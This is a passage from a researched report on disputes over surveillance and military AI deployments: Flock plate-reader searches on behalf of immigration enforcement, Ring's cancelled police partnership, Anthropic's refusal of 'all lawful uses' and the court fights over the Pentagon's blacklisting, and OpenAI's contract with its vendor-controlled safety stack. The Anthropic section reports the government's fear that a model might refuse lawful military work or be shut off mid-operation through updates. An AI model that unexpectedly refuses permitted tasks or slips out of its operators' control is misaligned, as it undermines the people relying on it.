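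| Can an outsider check? | In part, from Microsoft's statements and press reports | Only through leaks | Only through leaks |

Microsoft's cut-off counts as a deployment change, and an unusual one because the customer was a foreign army in the middle of a conflict. It changed where Unit 8200 did the work, but nobody has shown that the unit recorded fewer calls afterwards, and an Israeli security official told the Associated Press that the decision would not damage the military's operational capabilities. On the available evidence, Google's and Amazon's answers are reputational responses.

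Foreign vendors may also find it harder to cut Israel off. In November 2026 Israel's AI chief, Erez Askal, warned of the risks of relying on foreign AI companies and said the country needed its own data centres.

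## Cities that questioned their camera vendors, 2025 to 2026

Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, supplies American police forces with cameras that read number plates. In 2025 and 2026 city councils and police chiefs began asking who else was searching those records, and many of them stopped buying. They feared that officers would track and arrest people, especially immigrants, so their concern was surveillance rather than weapons. The dispute is still informative because the objectors were paying customers, and customers had hardly spoken up over Project Maven or face recognition. Public records also let outsiders compare the company's statements with how police used its product.

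### How one search reaches thousands of cities

A Flock camera photographs the back of each car, and software reads the plate. A feature called "Vehicle Fingerprint" can also find a car without a plate by its paintwork or the objects in a truck bed, according to SlashGear's *Cities Are Fighting Back Against The Law-Breaking Flock License Plate Cameras*. Flock stores the records in its cloud, and until August 2026 it normally kept them for 30 days. Flock says the customer owns the data.

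Police forces can search each other's cameras, which makes each camera far more useful to them. An officer enters a plate and a reason, and can search cameras across the state or the country. Sinclair (2025) reported that the police chief of SeaTac, in Washington State, told the city council that "national lookup" lets officers follow a suspect who crosses a state line. Turning it on could also let forces elsewhere search the city's own records.

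Every network covered by a search logs who ran it, how many networks it covered and the stated reason. A small town's log therefore fills up with searches by officers who have no interest in the town. In Pflugerville, Texas, a resident found that 459 outside agencies had run 1.6 million searches, and the city cancelled its $87,500 contract (Petrovich, 2026, *Pflugerville Kills Flock Camera Deal After 1.6 Million Outside Searches Surface*). Most of those officers were probably searching the whole country at once, but each search also covered the movements of Pflugerville's drivers.

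In May 2025, a log from Danville, Illinois, gave the public its first broad view of immigration searches. Researchers obtained the log through a public records request and shared it with reporters. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* counted more than 4,000 lookups that local and state police had made for federal agencies or with a possible immigration focus. The reasons officers entered included "illegal immigration" and "ICE" (Immigration and Customs Enforcement). ICE had no contract with Flock, but local officers could search on its behalf.

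### Denial, admission and pause

Flock had insisted that it had no federal contracts, but on 25 August 2025 the Illinois secretary of state, Alexi Giannoulias, announced that US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had gained access to Illinois license plate data. He had begun an audit that summer after Texas officers used Flock's network to look for a woman who had had an abortion. A 2023 Illinois law forbids sharing plate data with police investigating out-of-state abortions or undocumented immigrants. CBP could reach 80,000 cameras nationwide, according to a 404 Media figure cited in Axios' *U.S. Customs and Border Protection accesses Illinois license plate data* (2025).

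Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, responded the same day in *Ensuring Local Compliance* (Langley, 2025). He conceded that some of the company's public statements had "inadvertently provided inaccurate information". Flock had no contract with any part of the Department of Homeland Security, but it had run pilots with CBP and with Homeland Security Investigations, a division of ICE. It had also not given federal users a separate status in the system. Langley said Flock had paused the pilots, would label federal users as "Federal" and would exclude them from statewide and nationwide lookup.

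Giannoulias's office said that Flock's leaders had not known about the CBP pilot. If so, the denial was an honest mistake, but Flock runs the whole system and could have avoided it by checking its logs before answering, as it did afterwards. Federal access also went beyond two pilots. According to 404 Media's *ICE, Secret Service, Navy All Had Access to Flock's Nationwide Network*, Senator Ron Wyden wrote that the Secret Service and the Navy's criminal investigators also had access, and that Homeland Security Investigations had run nearly 200 searches. Wyden advised local officials to remove the cameras.

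The University of Washington Center for Human Rights' *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025) used public records to show that at least eight police agencies in Washington State had shared their camera networks directly with the Border Patrol that year. Ten others had never authorised access, but federal officers reached their data through technical "back doors", according to Axios' summary of the findings, *Washington police data gaps let the feds in, report finds* (2025).

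Evanston and Oak Park, two Chicago suburbs, ended their contracts with Flock that August. Flock's chief legal officer blamed a communication error, and the company told a Chicago television station, "We hope to get those communities back" (Markoff, Tressel and Jones, 2025, *License plate reader company under investigation in Illinois speaks out*). A week later, Giannoulias's office found that police in nearby Forest Park had given CBP access through a system from Motorola Solutions, a rival vendor (Citizen Newspaper Group). Motorola helped shut off the access, but a city that had only switched vendors could have had the same problem again.

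Flock Safety's pause counts as a deployment change because federal officers lost their direct access. The Institute for Justice, a public interest law firm that litigates against license plate readers, predicted that the pause would do "very little" to protect people (*Public Interest Law Firm Responds to Flock Safety Pausing Federal Access*, 2025).

### The searches that continued

By early 2026, Flock had answered "No" on its website to the question of whether it shared data with ICE. That January, officers of the Florida Fish and Wildlife Conservation Commission ran 38 searches for immigration reasons, each covering more than 5,000 Flock networks. 404 Media's *Wildlife Conservation Police Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE* took these figures from a log that a sports journalist had obtained, which covered Ball State University in Indiana. Nine other agencies made immigration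 searches through the university's cameras that month, including the Texas Department of Public Safety and a police department in Fort Pierce, Florida.

All ten were state or local agencies, which is consistent with the federal pause having held. But the pause mattered less than it seemed to, because Governor Ron DeSantis had enrolled nearly 800 wildlife officers in 287(g), a federal programme that gives local officers some immigration powers. Flock's "Federal" label does not apply to them. The company replied that it blocks immigration searches where state law forbids such cooperation, and that customers elsewhere decide for themselves. ICE can still get the data even if both that reply and the "No" are accurate.

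Outside agencies could also get data from cameras that cities didn't control. More than 100 public school systems have installed Flock cameras, and logs from six Texas school districts showed that out-of-state police searched them far more often than the districts did, possibly without the districts' knowledge, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). In California, where state law restricts such sharing, 404 Media's *California Cops Investigate ‘Immigration Protest’ With AI-Camera System* found that police forces gave data to out-of-state agencies that searched on ICE's behalf.

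These findings all depended on the "reason" field in the logs, which was becoming less informative. Flock made log entries vaguer, and authorities advised officers to be "as vague as permissible". As a result, many entries now contain only the word "investigation". Jay Stanley of the ACLU told 404 Media that "this window of visibility is closing".

### Ring and the lost dog

Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, sells mainly to households. In January 2024 it closed a tool that let police ask owners for footage through its Neighbors app, but it later introduced a similar one, Community Requests. According to Gizmodo's *Ring Cancels Flock Safety Partnership Amid Backlash Over ‘Creepy’ Super Bowl Ad*, owners can choose to share video with police working on an active case, and an outside company handles the footage. In October 2025 Ring and Flock announced that Flock would become one such company.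 Amazon's pause on police face matching with Rekognition did not cover these tools or the Flock partnership.

On 8 February 2026 Ring ran a 30-second Super Bowl advertisement for Search Party, a feature that uses AI and doorbell cameras across a neighbourhood to find lost dogs. Many viewers worried that the same cameras could find a person. Search Party did not involve Flock, but four days after the advertisement Ring cancelled its partnership with Flock. In a blog post quoted in KFYR's *Amazon's Ring Cancels Partnership Amid Backlash From Super Bowl Ad* (2026), Ring called this a "joint decision" and said the work would take "significantly more time and resources than anticipated". Associated Press' *Amazon's Ring decides maybe partnering with a police surveillance firm* (2026) noted that Ring did not mention the advertisement. The timing makes the public reaction the more likely reason.

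The link was canceled before it launched. It is a clearer example of a prevented use than most, because both companies had already announced the plan. Police can still send Community Requests, and Ring had announced a similar arrangement with Axon in 2025.

Flock lost more than Ring did. *Cities join Amazon in cutting ties with license-plate reader Flock* (Gioino, 2026) reported that Boston, Flagstaff and Santa Clara had suspended or ended their contracts with Flock by early March. A Flock spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that communities removing its cameras were "just doing themselves a disservice". The spokesperson said the company could configure its system to fit local law and had "hard-coded guardrails" against immigration use in places such as San Francisco and Oakland.

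An audit in Oxnard, California, found that Flock had enabled a nationwide query that let outside agencies search the city's data without its approval, although the police had set the system to prevent this. In June, police in Dayton, Ohio, found more than 7,000 immigration-related searches by outsiders. The city stopped using Flock and covered all 72 cameras with rubbish bags to reassure residents that they were off.

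### How many cities left

The *Flock Termination Tracker*, kept by the California privacy group Secure Justice, counts contract terminations, suspensions and decisions not to renew, and dates each by the vote or announcement. It recorded 82 between 2021 and the end of May 2026, 39 of them in 2026, Common Dreams reported. By late August the total was 214, according to TechSpot (2026). The 90 that TechSpot reported for August exceeded the total for the previous seven months.

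Flock answered that in 2026 it had gained about ten new city partnerships for every non-renewal, but it gave neither number. If non-renewals meant all 165 departures that the tracker recorded that year, Flock would have signed about 1,650 new cities in under eight months, a third of the roughly 5,000 communities it serves. It was more likely counting only contracts that expired, not those that cities cancelled early or suspended. Even so, 214 departures are only about 4% of its communities, so the company was probably still growing.

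By August the complaints had spread beyond immigration. The Washington Post found about 50 officers accused of misusing plate readers, many of whom allegedly used them to follow current or former partners. *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (Smalley, 2026) describes an inspector general's audit alleging that over two months Los Angeles police had investigated 161 car owners whose vehicles Flock had wrongly flagged as stolen. Republican governors also restricted the cameras. Greg Abbott of Texas barred state agencies from spending public money on Flock cameras, and Florida banned all companies' plate readers from state highways, although its wildlife officers had been using Flock for ICE.

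### The changes of August 2026

On 13 August Flock announced its largest set of product changes, which Rankin and Lauer (2026) describe in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*.

- Flock cut the standard storage period from 30 days to seven, with longer storage for evidence tied to a case.
- Officers must enter a case code before each search, and the system flags emergency overrides for review.
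- Every police customer must use an audit tool that locks out an officer who searches abnormally until the force has reviewed the matter.
- Customers can choose which types of offence outside agencies may search their data for, and so can exclude immigration.

Langley said that many optional safeguards would become mandatory by 1 January 2027. That week, police in Savannah, Georgia, fired six employees after the voluntary version of the audit tool exposed searches for friends and family, which was evidence that the tool could work.

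Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice called the changes "window dressing" because police, not judges, would still decide whom to search for. The case code is more useful to a supervisor than to a resident, who cannot tell from a number what the case is about. The offence filter appears to depend on the searching officer's honesty, as the "reason" field did.

The storage limit is the most substantial change. It applies to customers who stay with the vendor, so it may protect more drivers than all the cancellations did. Police forces that follow the new standard can search only about a quarter as far back as before. But the limit does little for drivers whom police look for within a week of a journey.

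Cities continued to leave after the announcement. *Fort Wayne City Council rejects Flock camera contract* (Green, 2026) reported that Fort Wayne, Indiana, voted 8 to 0 to stop using the cameras twelve days after it. Alexandria, Virginia, cancelled in October. In November, San Diego's council voted unanimously to end its contract after several members had changed their minds. NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026) reported that the vote came around the time the city learned that an officer may have used the cameras to track a domestic violence victim.

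### What gave buyers their power

Contract renewal mattered most, because a council could leave by not agreeing to continue. Fort Wayne's contract had come up for renewal that summer. Los Angeles, one of Flock's largest customers, let its agreement lapse in June, and the police then demanded ownership of all the data and a ban on sharing it or using it to train AI (Rogelberg, 2026, *LAPD was one of Flock Safety's biggest government customers*). Pflugerville was too small to ask for such terms. Flock attributed the Los Angeles lapse to "misconceptions" but resumed negotiations within days. The two sides still had no deal in early September.

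Residents, reporters and researchers usually raised concerns first, and the city council, which signs the contract, then took them up. Residents got their evidence from public records and could use it when the council voted. The military cases are very different, because the buyer keeps the logs and wants the product.

Leaving a vendor could still be difficult. Plymouth cancelled its contract with Flock after the cameras wrongly flagged a journalist's car. A month later, Flock would not give a date for removing the cameras, so the police chief unplugged them. The journalist describes this in *My City Canceled Flock's Contract* (Feder, 2026).

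Leaving a vendor does not always end plate reading. Los Angeles police still had access to readers from Axon and Motorola. Other cities rejected the technology itself. *Flock is out* (Aleksey, 2026) reports that Albany, California, let its Flock contract end in September and also voted down a smaller replacement from Motorola. Alexandria's council planned rules for any future surveillance technology, and its vice mayor said the cancellation was not a vendor switch, according to *Alexandria cancels Flock contract; license plate cameras go dark Friday* (Belmore, 2026).

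Cities that dropped Flock also lost a tool that police use in investigations. Fortune (2026) reported that Flock credits its cameras with helping to close about a million investigations and find some 10,000 missing people in a year. The company's figures do not separate out cases that police would have solved anyway. Los Angeles's police chief, Jim McDonnell, called plate readers "a very valuable investigative tool" while his department was holding out for better terms.

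## Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's reply, 2026

The Pentagon, a paying customer of Anthropic, fell out with the company because it objected to the company setting limits at all, whereas the city councils that left Flock wanted tighter limits on how police used its cameras. Between January and March 2026, a contract negotiation led to a government finding that Anthropic's products endangered national security. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully.

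### The limits Anthropic started with

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the terms. By January 2026 the policy for those partners allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it kept two red lines against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

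Lin called the policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not see or block the Pentagon's requests to Claude Gov, and had no access to the risk scores that a monitoring tool gave each prompt. The red lines therefore depended on the Pentagon complying with them.

For two years the Pentagon showed no sign of concern about the limits. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million over two years. That autumn they discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two red lines. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft clauses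 from 4 December until 4 March.

### From the January directive to the March designation

On 3 January American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Press reports that Anthropic later submitted to a court said the company had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the capture. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), drawing on the court's opinion, reports a more damaging account from Michael. He wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and that this made him worry that the company might disable its software.

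Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use. Lin found nothing in the record to show whether the executive had asked about Claude's reliability, the operation's legality or something else. Michael identified no attempt to stop anything. The episode is weak evidence that Anthropic might sabotage its product. But rights groups had been urging Microsoft to find out what its military customers were doing, and the Pentagon held a single question of that kind against Anthropic.

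On 9 January Hegseth issued a directive that made "any lawful use" a required term in every Pentagon contract for AI services, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Later that month Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and the disagreement reached the newspapers. The private emails stayed polite. On 15 January Amodei wrote that Anthropic's proposals came from knowing how its models behave, and that the company was not second-guessing how the Pentagon conducts operations.

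Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said he had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would treat Claude as a danger to national security. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as indispensable and use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs.

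Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. According to Fortune (2026), the company told reporters that it was not walking away from the talks, but that the latest contract language had "made virtually no progress" on preventing the two uses.

At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation in a post on X. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", and that Anthropic was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

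Michael completed the four-page risk analysis on 2 March, after Hegseth had announced its conclusion. Hegseth signed the formal papers on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they never reached an agreement. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

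### Anthropic's case

The two red lines rest on different arguments, and the one on autonomous weapons is about reliability. A language model sometimes makes mistakes, which are more dangerous when it acts with little supervision. Amodei held that some uses are "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". Anthropic was well placed to judge this because it had trained and tested the model. By this reasoning, a better model might one day be able to do the work.

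The limit on surveillance is about the law, so it does not weaken as models improve. Anthropic told the Pentagon that AI enables a kind of surveillance lawmakers had not foreseen. For example, an agency can buy the location records of many phones from a data broker without a warrant. Until recently, learning much from those records would have taken a great many analysts, which protected most people. A model can read all the records and combine them with other data. Each step may be lawful, so an "all lawful uses" clause would permit the result. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

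Amodei wrote that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, not Anthropic, and he offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. That offer is the best answer to the charge that Anthropic was holding the military hostage, but it is incomplete because the move took more than six months.

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main argument is that Anthropic, as an unelected company, has no right to decide what the military may do. Voters choose the president and Congress, who make those decisions, and officers answer for how they carry them out. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

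Michael said that at the 4 December meeting, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. An officer with seconds to stop an incoming missile does not have time to call a supplier. Lin treated this as an offer to relax the usage policy, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations. Both descriptions can be right, because an exception granted by phone relaxes the policy but still requires the company's permission.

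Even without the telephone call, someone has to interpret the red lines. "Mass surveillance" has no agreed definition, and some missile defences already pick their own targets under human supervision. If Anthropic's reading prevails, the company decides what the military may do in hard cases. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at a think tank close to the administration, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that commanders cannot be sure they can rely on a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses of critical AI.

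The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that work without human involvement. If so, the two limits would have restricted the Pentagon little. The Pentagon replies that the precedent would restrict it more, because every supplier could then attach its own conditions.

That reply is stronger against the surveillance limit than against the weapons limit. Manufacturers routinely tell buyers not to use a part outside the conditions it was tested in, and a ban on putting an unreliable model in charge of weapons is close to such a warning. The surveillance limit is a judgement about what the government should be allowed to do to its citizens, which a parts supplier does not normally make.

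The "any lawful use" standard is also weak because the Pentagon writes its own directive on autonomous weapons, and so partly decides for itself which uses of them are lawful.

### The case for leaving it to Congress

Some people think Congress should set the limits, rather than Anthropic or the Pentagon, because it debates in public, answers to voters and can bind every vendor at once. A limit in Anthropic's contract applies only to Anthropic's product, and by May the Pentagon had agreements with eight other companies. Anthropic's argument that surveillance law is out of date also supports this view, since it is an argument for changing the law.

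Until Congress acts, either the vendor's contract or the executive's reading of existing law sets the limit. Under the January directive, the executive's reading does. Congress may take years to act. Amazon and Microsoft have been waiting since 2020 for a national law on police face recognition.

### The California ruling

Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic filed challenges in two courts on 9 March. One, section 3252 of the military code, dates from 2010 and covers sensitive defence systems. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, allows companies to challenge decisions only in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

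In San Francisco, Lin heard the case on section 3252 along with Anthropic's challenge to the two social media posts. On 26 March she suspended all three measures while the case continued. Her order still allowed the Pentagon to stop buying Claude by ordinary means. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay.

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost everything. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into it or otherwise subvert it. Congress was worried about hidden tampering, and she held that an open disagreement over contract terms is different.

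Much of her ruling was based on how the product works. Once Anthropic delivers a Claude model to a military system, it cannot reach, alter or switch off that copy, and the copy does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic must train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud companies test before they use it. The government did not dispute any of this, and its account of the risk changed during the case. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation, but a week later he wrote only about the risk in updates. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its only remaining claim was that it could not trust the company.

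Lin then asked why it had lost that trust. Michael listed Anthropic's contract terms in his analysis, but he also complained that the company was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for public criticism, and the Fifth Amendment by giving it no chance to respond first. The government's other conduct supported her conclusion. It had considered compelling Anthropic to supply the military, it had kept negotiating after the designation, and from April it was discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills.

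She also found procedural faults. Pentagon rules require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael did it while negotiating the contract. Nothing in the record showed that anyone had weighed milder measures. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all commercial dealings with Anthropic. Anthropic lost one major claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

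### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The D.C. Circuit was less receptive, and on 8 April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during an armed conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

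On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, in case No. 26-1049. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Rao. The 2018 law has a broader definition than section 3252, and the majority read it to cover the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

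Anthropic argued that it had no back door or kill switch. The appeals court majority replied that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the Pentagon cannot stay on an old version for long or, as Judge Katsas put it, use systems that "remain trapped in amber". Over time, Anthropic could therefore build into Claude a refusal that the military does not want. Katsas also worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" in the middle of an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

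The argument about updates has merit, and testing does not fully answer it, because tests could miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances. But the argument applies to every company that trains its own models. A vendor that has signed an "any lawful use" clause still controls how its next model is trained. In the California case, the government's own lawyers wrote that the danger of secret changes remained "regardless" of the Pentagon's contractual rights. Signing the clause may show that a vendor is willing to cooperate, but it does not remove the risk the majority relied on.

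The majority also held that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of taking milder measures, without examining each contractor's use of Claude. It held that any mistake in giving notice was harmless, because the Pentagon sent its supporting documents on 19 March, Anthropic replied, and Hegseth refused on 3 June to change his decision.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because the law lists "manipulate" beside words such as "sabotage", she read the word as covering deliberate subversion and deception. She did not think Congress meant it to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. She also warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

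### Where the two courts conflict

The rulings on the two statutes are compatible. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But the courts drew opposite conclusions about free speech from the same events.

Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces a passage in which Katsas concludes from the timeline that Amodei's refusal caused the Pentagon to act. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a large contract and kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay. The Pentagon acted only when he refused the term. Lin used a longer timeline, noting that the restrictions had been in place for two years without trouble and that nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

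The two explanations are hard to separate because Amodei refused the term and criticised the Pentagon in the same statement. Hegseth made his threat on 24 February, before that statement, and tied it to the contract term, which gives some support to Katsas's view of why the Pentagon stopped using Claude. But a dispute over one contract does not explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude, or why an arms maker could not buy it for its accounts department. Lin was also judging those wider bans, and the evidence that they were punishment is much stronger.

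| Measure | Basis | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Order to all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, 27 February | Trump's post | Blocked by Lin |
| Ban on military contractors' commercial dealings with Anthropic, 27 February | Hegseth's post | Struck down by Lin; the government had conceded it had no statutory basis |
| Designation as a supply chain risk, 3 March | Section 3252 | Set aside by Lin |
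| Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, 3 March | The 2018 law | Upheld by the D.C. Circuit; rehearing request pending |

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending when he wrote on 20 November.

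Most outside briefs in the D.C. Circuit case supported Anthropic. They came from 149 former judges, former service secretaries, the ACLU, the libertarian Cato Institute, technology trade associations, Catholic theologians, and employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google. The docket lists one outside brief for the Pentagon, from Thayer. Many of Anthropic's supporters were defending limits on government power and did not necessarily agree with its red lines.

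### Removal from military systems

Civilian agencies acted first. Within hours of Trump's post, the government's personnel office blocked Claude and the General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, suspended it. The Treasury and the State Department followed within days. Lin's March order lifted the ban on Claude at these agencies but could not require them to use it.

The Pentagon took much longer because it used Claude in more of its work. In his refusal, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the military and intelligence agencies relied on Claude for tasks such as intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation. Claude was also built into Palantir's Maven system. The 180 days ended on 1 September. Ten days later, the Pentagon was still preparing to move the last of its classified AI work to other vendors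 by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Its chief technology officer said that month that about 90% had moved (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

For more than six months, the Pentagon kept using a product it had called an unacceptable threat, and it was at war for part of that time. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that this made no sense. The continued use contradicts Michael's original fear that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. It fits the argument about updates better, since a customer worried about future versions can keep the version it has tested while it looks for a replacement.

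Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. In April, news outlets reported that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos. By September the administration was openly divided. A senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist in response to remarks by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

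Anthropic had asked the Pentagon to rule out two uses of Claude and was willing to support nearly everything else. Its refusal led to a large change in deployment, as the Pentagon ended intelligence and planning work to which neither side had objected, and other vendors took it over. There is no public evidence that the military had used Claude for either of the two uses, so nobody can show that the refusal stopped them. Anthropic did keep its own models out of both, which matters to users and employees who object to taking part.

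### Other customers and sales

Hegseth's post quickly affected Anthropic's other customers because it seemed to forbid any military contractor to buy from the company for any purpose. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence. Trade associations told Lin that their members were losing contracts and did not know which rules applied to them.

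Contractors had reason to be confused. The law firm Wiley noted in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* that the government had not issued a formal exclusion order under the 2018 law or any government-wide instructions, so contractors had to decide whether to obey a social media post. Some law firms advised clients to rethink their dealings with Anthropic, since the Pentagon can decline to renew a contract without giving a reason.

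The September ruling revived the question of whether companies that work on Pentagon systems should drop Anthropic's products entirely. Lawyers at Blank Rome told contractors to assess this, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The ruling does not require contractors to stop using the products in their other business, but a company that uses Claude throughout its offices may find it cheaper to remove it than to prove that it wasn't used in any military work.

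Nobody can say how much the full set of bans would have cost Anthropic. The company estimated that they would remove 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and cut its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown that spring. Lin gave this little weight because her order had by then suspended the bans, which were in full force for only 27 days.

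Despite the remaining exclusion, Anthropic sold shares to the public in November in an offering of about $81 billion, according to Associated Press. The company had enough commercial business to keep growing after losing its largest military customer. The same refusal would have done much more financial damage to a vendor as dependent on one Pentagon contract as Clarifai was in 2017.

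## OpenAI's Pentagon contract and the users who left, 2026

On the evening of 27 February 2026, hours after Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Over the next four days, Americans deleted the ChatGPT app at about three times the usual rate. This was the largest recorded objection by ordinary users to a military AI contract. OpenAI announced extra contract terms within three days, but it has never published the whole contract.

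### What OpenAI signed

Altman had publicly supported Anthropic's two red lines (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*), and he now said the Pentagon agreed with them too. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: no mass surveillance of Americans, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as those in a "social credit" system.

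The contract clauses that OpenAI published with the list are weaker than the list itself. They let the Pentagon use the models "for all lawful purposes", the kind of term Anthropic had refused. They bar the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". The standard in Pentagon Directive 3000.09 is "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the directive lets senior officials approve a weapon that picks its own targets. Using the models in such a weapon would cross OpenAI's red line but might not break its contract.

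OpenAI said the contract referred to laws and policies as they then stood, so later changes could not loosen it. This mattered in June, when Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. The published text dates the directive only in a sentence about testing, and the sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, wrote that without the full agreement, the public could not judge how the contract would keep out later changes (Tillipman 2026, *Military AI Policy by Contract*).

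OpenAI put more weight on how it would deliver the models, which would run only in the cloud, behind a "safety stack" of filters that OpenAI controls and updates. OpenAI staff with security clearances would also be involved. If this works as described, OpenAI has a check that Anthropic lacked, since Anthropic could not see or block the Pentagon's requests to Claude Gov.

OpenAI also argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device, which the contract does not cover. A drone that must keep working after it loses its radio link would need one, but a weapon that stays connected can take instructions from a model in a data centre. The engineer's talking rifle mount worked in much the same way until OpenAI cut off its access in 2025.

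The safety stack could also conflict with the rest of the contract. Tillipman asked which provision would apply if the filters blocked a lawful request. Hegseth's January directive to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" suggests the Pentagon would want the request allowed. Altman told staff he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough that the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one rival, presumably Elon Musk's xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted.

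### A weekend of deleted apps

The best-known figure comes from the app analytics firm Sensor Tower, which estimated that American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% from Friday 27 February to Saturday 28 February (Lee, 2026, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*).

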